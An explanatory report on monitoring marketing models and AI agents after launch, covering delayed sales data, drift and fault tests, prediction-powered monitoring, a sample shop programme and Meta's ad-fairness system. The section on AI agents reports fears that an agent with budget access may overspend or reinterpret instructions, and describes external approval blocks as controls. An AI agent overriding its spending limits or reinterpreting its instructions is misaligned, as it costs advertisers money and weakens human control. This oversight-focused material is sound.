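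In the main tests, the researchers specified which faults they had added when running the method. They relaxed this in an experiment with four faults at once, where the errors shrank as they specified more of the faults.

They also followed the streaming model through 12 simulated weeks with five faults. The true outcomes took 37 days to arrive, because the model scored subscriptions seven days before they expired and customers then had 30 days to renew. In week 6, the biggest visible fault was a lookup of customer profiles that failed for many people, but repairing it would have helped little. A fault in how the software recorded payment types mattered more. In week 12, updating the old listening figures would have lowered the F1 score.

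But the method missed the sharp decline in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. Marketers would most want an early warning in a week like that. The researchers had not caused the decline with the faults they introduced, and they do not know what did.

All the faults were simulated, so it isn't clear how well companies would identify real ones. Leest and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply directly to models that retrain continually, as Google's bidding models do.

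### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

A small number of true results can detect changes that no amount of customer data would reveal. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true results with many predicted ones. Suppose a shop uses a second language model to judge its customer chat. The judge marks 6% of 1,000 replies as wrong. Staff check another 50 replies chosen at random and find that 8% are wrong, while the judge marks only 4% of those 50 as wrong. The judge seems to miss some errors, so the shop adds the difference:

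estimated error rate = 6% + (8% − 4%) = 10%

The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the judge is poor. In the general version, the method multiplies both of the judge's figures by a number η (eta):

estimate = η × judge's rate on unchecked replies + true rate on checked replies − η × judge's rate on checked replies

When η = 0, the judge has no effect. The method sets η from past data and raises it when the judge's verdicts have closely tracked the true errors.

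The shop would then monitor the chat as follows:

1. Measure the error rate at launch, and choose how large an increase it will tolerate.
2. In each period, check a few replies at random and have the judge assess many more.
3. Combine the results with the formula, and average the estimates for all periods since launch.
4. Subtract a margin for chance, which gives a cautious lower limit for the average error rate.
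5. Raise the alarm if that lower limit exceeds a cautious upper limit for the launch rate plus the tolerated increase.

The margin allows for the shop's repeated checks. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 25%, however long the monitoring lasts. By comparison, the earlier shop with 200 daily checks had two false alarms every day. A company could choose a lower limit, but warnings would come later. The guarantee requires true results from a random sample in every period, but it holds even if the judge is poor, and for any kind of change.

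In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to the pictures given to an image classifier. They had one true label and 15 predicted ones in each period. The average error passed the tolerated level in period 600. The new method raised the alarm at about period 760, a method that used only the true labels raised it at about period 800, and a method that used no true labels never raised it.

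In another experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder from period 200. The average error passed the limit at period 280, and the alarm came at about 500, compared with 530 using true labels alone. With a more accurate judge, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about 450. In separate trials without a harmful change, false alarms stayed below their target.

The method modestly reduces the number of true labels needed to detect a decline. Once the questions became harder, it needed about 300 true labels to raise the alarm, compared with about 330 when true labels were used alone. A shop that checked ten replies a day, and had the judge assess another 150, would collect about 300 true labels in a month.

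Part of the wait comes from averaging over the whole period since launch. Suppose a chat system gets 5% of replies wrong for 100 days and 15% after that, and the shop will tolerate an average of 10%. Even with perfect measurements, the average takes another 100 days to reach 10%. The shop could detect the decline sooner by restarting the average at every supplier update, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

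A more basic limit is that the method, like any other, has to wait for sales results, because staff can't find out today whether a visitor will buy next week. The sales that arrive early are not a random sample, because they come from people who decide quickly. For conversions, the method's main benefit is that it needs fewer true results. It suits chat replies and advertising copy better, because staff can check those the same day. Even then, the monitor treats the staff's verdicts as correct, so if reviewers catch only 31% of rule errors, as in Beck and colleagues' experiment, it tracks only the errors they catch.

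### What a marketer can know after a day, a week and a month

How soon a decline shows depends on its size and on the number of sales. The shop with 1,000 clicks a day, a 2% conversion rate and 40% of the outstanding sales arriving each day would expect eight recorded sales after one day. If the true rate had halved, it would expect four, but it would record four or fewer about 10% of the time even at the normal rate. After a week, it would expect 111 recorded sales at the normal rate and 55 at half that rate, a difference that is hard to miss. A smaller fall, from 2% to 1.7%, would reduce the week's expected total to about 94, but the total would be that low about 6% of the time without any decline. After a month, the same fall would reduce expected sales from 570 to about 485, a total that would occur by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 months.

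| | Within a day | Within a week | Within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay model | A rough conversion rate, if customers buy at their usual speed | A large fall, and some evidence of whether customers are buying less or only later | Moderate falls |
| Drift alarm | A sudden change of audience or a broken data field, but not its effect on sales | Whether the change has lasted | Slow changes of audience, if the reference sample is old enough |
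| Model's own confidence | Expected sales from today's audience, if each type of customer behaves as before | The same, with the first real sales to compare | Whether the earlier estimates were right, for products that people buy quickly |
| Counterfactual test | The likely effect of known faults and a new audience | Which faults to repair first | Still no true outcomes in the streaming case, which took 37 days |
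| Prediction-powered monitoring of chat | Little, unless staff check hundreds of replies | A severe decline, with about 40 checks a day | A severe decline, with about ten checks a day |

A model that forecasts a year's spending, like the one at ASOS, doesn't fit this timetable. The shop can immediately estimate the effect of a new mix of customers, but if the same customers have started to spend less, the earliest evidence will be in their purchases.

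## What continuous monitoring would require

Besides dealing with late sales results, a company that wants to monitor its marketing continuously has to decide what to measure, who investigates an alarm and who may stop a campaign, and there are no standard answers to these questions yet.

### Present practice

In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, asked people who build, use and study AI how they monitor it after launch. Its staff held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort the results into six kinds of monitoring. For the clothes shop, these would cover questions such as:

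- Functionality: do the scores still pick out likely buyers?
- Operations: is the customer chat running, and what does each reply cost?
- Human factors: do customers know they are talking to software?
- Security: can a visitor trick the chat into offering a 90% discount?
- Compliance: do the advertisements follow advertising law?
- Large-scale impacts: do the shop's offers leave out whole groups of people?

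The result is a list of problems rather than a standard. Participants asked who should monitor an AI system, who should repair it and how often to check. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another open question is when an AI feature inside a commercial product is too small a change to need monitoring, which matters to any shop that uses Meta's image touch-ups. Participants also mentioned the cost and the difficulty of hiring qualified staff. One warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so a shop can't estimate its error rate from the replies.

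These are the views of interested experts, and two of the workshops were by invitation only. Rao and colleagues report more than 250 participants, but their figures for the three workshops add up to 216.

In their review of 94 sources, Naveed and colleagues found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still choose most of the measures and do much of the investigating. The review's summary also lists responding to problems as a job that needs people, but in its detailed results, the two kinds of response it counted, blocking bad output and retraining, are mostly automatic. Both could be true if software handles the simple responses and people decide on the repairs.

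There is little evidence about how well these monitoring methods work. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine report tests in live production. Many of the sources are vendors' websites. Sentry, for example, claims its product helps engineers resolve incidents 20–30% faster, but Naveed and colleagues treat this as a claim without a formal evaluation.

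Only two of the 94 sources cover monitoring for concept drift, the change that nearly doubled the shop's cost per sale in the earlier example. Many others cover tracking predictive accuracy, which would reveal the drift once sales results arrive. No source covers the whole chain from incoming data to business results, so a company that buys one tool will probably have gaps to fill.

Neither study shows how many companies monitor their AI, because NIST collected opinions and the review counted publications.

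### A monitoring programme for one shop

The monitoring programme below is for a hypothetical shop that spends about £400 a day on advertising. This brings in 1,000 clicks and 20 sales a day, at an advertising cost of £20 per sale. A supplier refits the shop's customer-scoring model every week, and an AI agent can adjust the shop's campaigns.

| | Measure | How often | Owner | Threshold | Response |
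|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Platform's count of sales as a share of the shop's own orders | Daily, by software | Web developer | Up or down by half over three days | Hold spending at its usual level and check the tracking tag |
| Scores | Number of customers flagged as likely to leave | After each weekly refit | Email manager | Up or down by a quarter | Hold the discount emails and trace the cause |
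| Spending | Money spent and sales made | Continuously, by software | Advertising manager | £500 spent, or ten sales or fewer, in a day | Pause the campaign |
| Advertisements | Text and pictures that break the shop's rules | Software checks all; a person reads 100 a week | Brand manager | One false claim or altered product | Withdraw it and restore the approved version |
| Customer groups | Share of likely buyers the model finds in each group | Twice a year | Data analyst | 15 points below the launch result | Stop using the scores to choose who gets offers |
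| Agent actions | Changes to budgets and audiences | Before any large change | Advertising manager | More than £50 a day, or any new audience | Software blocks the change until a person approves it |

The thresholds allow for random variation. If the tracking tag starts counting every sale twice, the platform's three-day share will be a third above normal after one day and two-thirds above normal after two. The alarm will sound on the second day, about when Google's bidding model would be adjusting to the false figures. A lower threshold would catch the error a day earlier but give more false alarms.

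The audit of customer groups is infrequent because the small group supplies only ten likely buyers a month. With six months of results, an audit would detect the earlier fall from 80% to 61% about 78% of the time and give a false alarm less than once in 100 audits.

Some checks should happen after specific events rather than on a schedule. When a supplier replaces a model, the shop should rerun its test questions and read a new sample of advertisements that day. The shop also needs to run an occasional holdout experiment, because nothing in the table shows whether the advertising causes any sales.

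Each owner needs a deputy and permission to act without a meeting. In a small team, one person may have all six jobs. This works if software does the daily checks, but somebody else has to receive the alarms when that person is on holiday.

### Following one alarm

Suppose the email manager sees on Monday that the model has flagged 2,000 of the shop's 10,000 customers as likely to leave, up from 1,000 a week earlier. She holds the emails offering them a £10 voucher, without waiting to learn the cause of the increase. If 150 of the extra 1,000 customers were going to buy that week anyway, sending them vouchers would waste £1,500, while a day's delay costs very little.

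*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to investigate such alarms, using the similar example of a company that sends promotions to customers who may leave. The investigator asks which part of the system changed, then which component of that part, and finally whether something outside the company explains the change.

The shop can answer the first question by running each week's model on each week's customer data. The table shows how many customers each model flags in each week's data.

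| | Last week's data | This week's data |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's model | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| This week's model | 1,050 | 2,000 |

The new data add 900 customers with the old model and 950 with the new one, or 925 on average. The new model adds 50 with the old data and 100 with the new data, or 75 on average. The two averages add up to the 1,000 extra customers, with more than 90% of the increase coming from the data. This kind of average is called a Shapley value, and Leest and colleagues suggest it as one way to divide a change among its possible causes.

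The next step is to examine the data itself. Recorded website visits fell to zero for many customers on Saturday, when the web developer installed a new version of the code that counts visits, so those customers only appear to have lost interest.

If the shop had found no fault, it would have looked for an outside cause such as a delivery strike or a school holiday. The same week in previous years might show a similar fall. Leest and colleagues accept that some changes will remain unexplained, because the company may not have recorded their causes.

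The response depends on the diagnosis:

| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| Broken visit counter | Restore the old code, repair the missing records and score the customers again |
| New version of the model | Return to last week's version, if the supplier allows it, and test the new one |
| Customers really are visiting less | Send a limited number of discounts, and retrain when the sales results arrive |

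Here the developer restores the old code and recovers the missing visits from the website's logs. The model now flags about 1,050 customers, and the emails go out on Tuesday. Retraining the model immediately would have been a mistake, because it would have learned from the false zeros.

In a large company, each step may belong to a different team. Data engineers maintain the customer records, machine-learning engineers run the model, and marketing staff decide who gets an offer. Identifying the step that caused a problem also shows which team to call. A shop that pays a vendor for its scores may not be able to run last week's model, but it can still compare this week's visit counts with last week's.

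Leest and colleagues illustrate their proposal but don't test it on a live system. Real alarms may also have several causes at once. If the visit counter had failed during a delivery strike, repairing the code would have removed only part of the increase.

### What the programme costs

This is a rough estimate of the time the programme would take once it is running:

| Task | Minutes per week |
|---|---|
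| Data checks | 10 |
| Customer scores | 15 |
| Spending | 15 |
| Reading 100 advertisements at 20 seconds each | 35 |
| Two audits of customer groups a year, 13 hours each | 30 |
| Agent actions | 30 |
| Investigating alarms | 45 |
| Total | 180 |

At £30 an hour, three hours a week would cost about £4,700 a year, or roughly 3% of the shop's advertising budget. Setting up the software would cost extra.

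Suppose a fault doubles the true cost of each sale, wasting half of the £400 daily budget. If the programme finds the fault in three days, and the shop would otherwise have noticed it in its monthly accounts after 30, the shop saves 27 × £200 = £5,400. One such fault a year would pay for the programme. Drift that the bidding model corrects by itself within two days doesn't count, because finding it would save little.

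A shop that spends £500 a week on advertising would save only about £960 per fault, so it would need about five faults a year to justify the same programme. Half an hour of checks a week would suit it better, at a cost of about £780 a year. That is enough time to test the spending cap occasionally, compare the sales the platform reports with the shop's own orders, and look at some live advertisements.

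The same reasoning gives a partial answer to the NIST participants' question about how often to check. Let c be the cost of one check, f the average number of faults per day and L the loss per day from a fault. If the shop checks every T days, a fault runs for T ÷ 2 days on average before somebody finds it:

cost per day = c ÷ T + f × L × T ÷ 2

The first part falls as checks become rarer and the second part rises. The total is lowest when:

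T = √(2c ÷ (f × L))

If a check costs £15 and there are two faults a year, each losing £200 a day, T is about five days. For the shop that spends £500 a week, it is about 12 days. A company that spends £40,000 a day should check twice a day, which in practice means using software. If a fault costs four times as much per day, a company should check twice as often.

The formula assumes that every check finds the fault, and the shop can only guess the fault rate until it has kept a record for a year or two. The formula also counts only money. A biased model may cost the shop almost nothing, so the formula would never justify the audits of customer groups, and the shop has to decide on those for other reasons.

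### Can AI do the watching?

Some advertising agencies already use AI agents for part of this work. In *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Elizabeth Harden of the media agency WPP Media described agents that watch live campaigns, flag anomalies and suggest why results have changed. Harden also thinks people should be involved in every task.

Brinsa, a consultant, asks whether the software enforces that rule. An agent with permission to change a budget can do so even if its written instructions forbid it. In the shop's programme, software outside the agent blocks large changes until somebody approves them, so the limit holds even if the agent misinterprets an instruction.

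Advertisers have reason to want such limits. At an industry conference in May 2026, one executive worried that an agent might spend a quarter's budget in a weekend, according to Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying*. Another participant, speaking anonymously, said an agent will "reinterpret your intent over time". The drug company Bayer caps what AI tools can spend and requires a person to approve their recommended changes (Digiday, 2026). The agency OMD expected agents to start making some campaign decisions in the second half of the year, also with human approval.

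Agents seem better at noticing changes than at judging them. Intelligent Artifice's *2 levels of semi-autonomous agents for Meta Ads*, a practitioner's newsletter, describes agents that can update charts of a Meta account every Monday. A chart might show a shift towards still images, but this could be a problem or a deliberate test. The newsletter recommends that a person read the output before anyone acts on it.

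The head of marketing at PropellerAds, an advertising company, says in TechRadar's *Where should AI agents stop and human judgement begin?* that an agent using last night's data has no information about a rival's announcement that morning, but would still let agents do routine jobs such as pausing campaigns that reach their budget caps. Newman (2026) lists noisy alerts and late conversions among the difficulties in *Building an AI agent for ad management*, so replacing the person who watches the dashboard with an agent doesn't remove the problems with the data.

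Checking advertisements is a more promising job for AI. Suppose an AI reviewer reads 2,000 advertisements, ten of which are faulty. It catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, or about 60. A person then reads only the 68 flagged advertisements, which takes 23 minutes instead of the 11 hours needed for all 2,000. She is also more likely to stay alert, because one in every eight or nine advertisements she reads is faulty, rather than one in 200.

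It is hard to know how many faults the AI reviewer misses. Reading 100 of the advertisements it passed would give the shop only about a 10% chance of finding either of the two faulty ones it missed. The shop could instead add 50 advertisements with known faults to the reviewer's queue, without publishing them. If the reviewer catches 40, its true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between two-thirds and nine-tenths. The shop would have to repeat this test whenever the reviewer's model changed.

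A second AI reviewer may help less than it seems to. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, together they will miss only 4%. But if they use the same underlying model, they may miss the same faults, and together they could still miss close to 20%.

The research gives little basis for estimating what share of errors monitoring catches in general. Naveed and colleagues found that language models are now commonly used to judge the quality and safety of generated text, but most of the evidence on monitoring generative AI comes from industry sources and sellers' claims. An AI reviewer can also give different verdicts on the same text, as GPT-4o did when it rechecked the sales pitches from El and Zou's study.

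### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta's advertising system has had formal limits, automatic corrections and an outside reviewer. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) recounts that researchers had found Meta's software showed housing and job advertisements to audiences skewed by race and gender, even when the advertiser chose a balanced audience. Meta settled a case with the US Justice Department in 2022 and introduced the Variance Reduction System for housing advertisements in 2023.

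The system compares two audiences. The first is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has recently seen any advertisement on Meta. Meta works out each group's share of all the advertisements those people saw in the past 30 days. It then calculates each group's share of the views of this particular advertisement, and adds up the differences:

gap = ½ × sum over groups of |share of all views − share of this advertisement's views|

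This is the same distance, d, that we used earlier to measure how far a shop's audience had moved since its launch check. If Black users account for 42% of all views and White users for 58%, but an advertisement's views split 62% to 38%, the gap is ½ × (20 + 20) = 20 percentage points. Meta uses self-reported gender and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

When the gap is too wide, Meta changes the advertiser's bids for some users. Its auction ranks advertisements by this formula:

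total value = bid × predicted chance of a response + quality score

In a hypothetical example, a bid of £2 multiplied by a 2% chance, plus a quality score of 0.01, gives a total of 0.05. Raising the bid to £3 for a group that has seen too little of the advertisement increases the total to 0.07, so the advertisement wins more auctions for that group's attention.

The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements that must stay within each limit. These are the targets for advertisements with at least 1,000 views:

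| Largest gap allowed | Gender | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 91.7% of advertisements | 81.0% |
| 5 points | 84.5% | 61.0% |

Every four months, Meta sends figures to an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, although the Justice Department had to consent. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Guidehouse recalculates the gaps from Meta's figures and compares them with the targets. Guidehouse has no access to Meta's internal data, runs no test advertisements and receives no information on costs. It can therefore find errors in Meta's arithmetic but has little means of checking the figures themselves.

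In their own test, Imana and colleagues placed 36 pairs of identical advertisements for things like hair products, golf and university courses, at $20 each. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing, which switches the system on, and left the other unlabelled. None was really for housing, because leaving the label off a real housing advertisement would have broken Meta's rules.

In the 18 pairs that measured race, the gap was more than 10 points for every unlabelled advertisement and below 10 points for every labelled one, with 15 of the labelled ones below 5 points. Gender gaps were already below 5 points in 15 of 18 pairs without the system, so there was less to correct.

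This comparison slightly favours Meta. Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's target audience shares, so they estimated them from the average of the labelled advertisements, which makes those advertisements look close to the target. But the system clearly had an effect, since the hair-product advertisement's audience was about 60–65% Black without it and 43–44% with it.

With this improvement, the labelled advertisements reached about 10% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more to reach each thousand people. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. A housing advertisement can therefore meet the fairness target while reaching fewer people in both groups. Guidehouse would not notice, because the targets don't cover reach or cost.

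The targets have other gaps:

- They count views, not people. Showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.
- They count advertisements, not their size. Using a sample of political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could leave out the largest 19% and still meet the 81% target for race. Those advertisements received 79% of all views. This shows what the rules allow, not what Meta has done.

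Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, with much weaker results. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advertisement as a job or credit offer, 55–60% of its viewers were Black, close to the share without correction. That test used only one advertisement with three audiences, but it suggests that a binding target made a difference.

The court's oversight of the settlement was due to end in June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the settlement's targets or pay for outside reviews, although the laws against housing discrimination still apply. Imana and colleagues designed their test so that any advertiser could repeat it, and repeating it is one way to check whether the system still works.

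### Which legal duties apply

The clothes shop isn't bound by a comparable settlement, and most marketing software falls outside the strictest AI rules. The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to collect data on how the systems perform for as long as they are in use. Companies that use such systems must monitor them according to the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee them, and stop using them if they appear to present a serious risk. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.

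The list includes decisions about jobs, education, credit and essential services. It doesn't include choosing who sees product advertisements, setting a bid or predicting which customers will stop shopping. But a retailer may still need to monitor software that targets its job advertisements or assesses whether a customer can have credit, because both are on the list.

Advertising rules cover much more of what the shop does. Under the UK's advertising code, advertisers are mainly responsible for their advertisements, even when an agency or platform helps make them. Advertisers must also have evidence for factual claims before publishing them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a deceptive advertisement even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone.

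These rules don't require a monitoring programme or specify how often to check. But a shop can't hold evidence for a claim it doesn't know it is making. If Google's software adds "waterproof" to the description of a coat that is only shower-resistant, the shop may be held responsible for the claim, and its approval of the original wording will be a poor defence.
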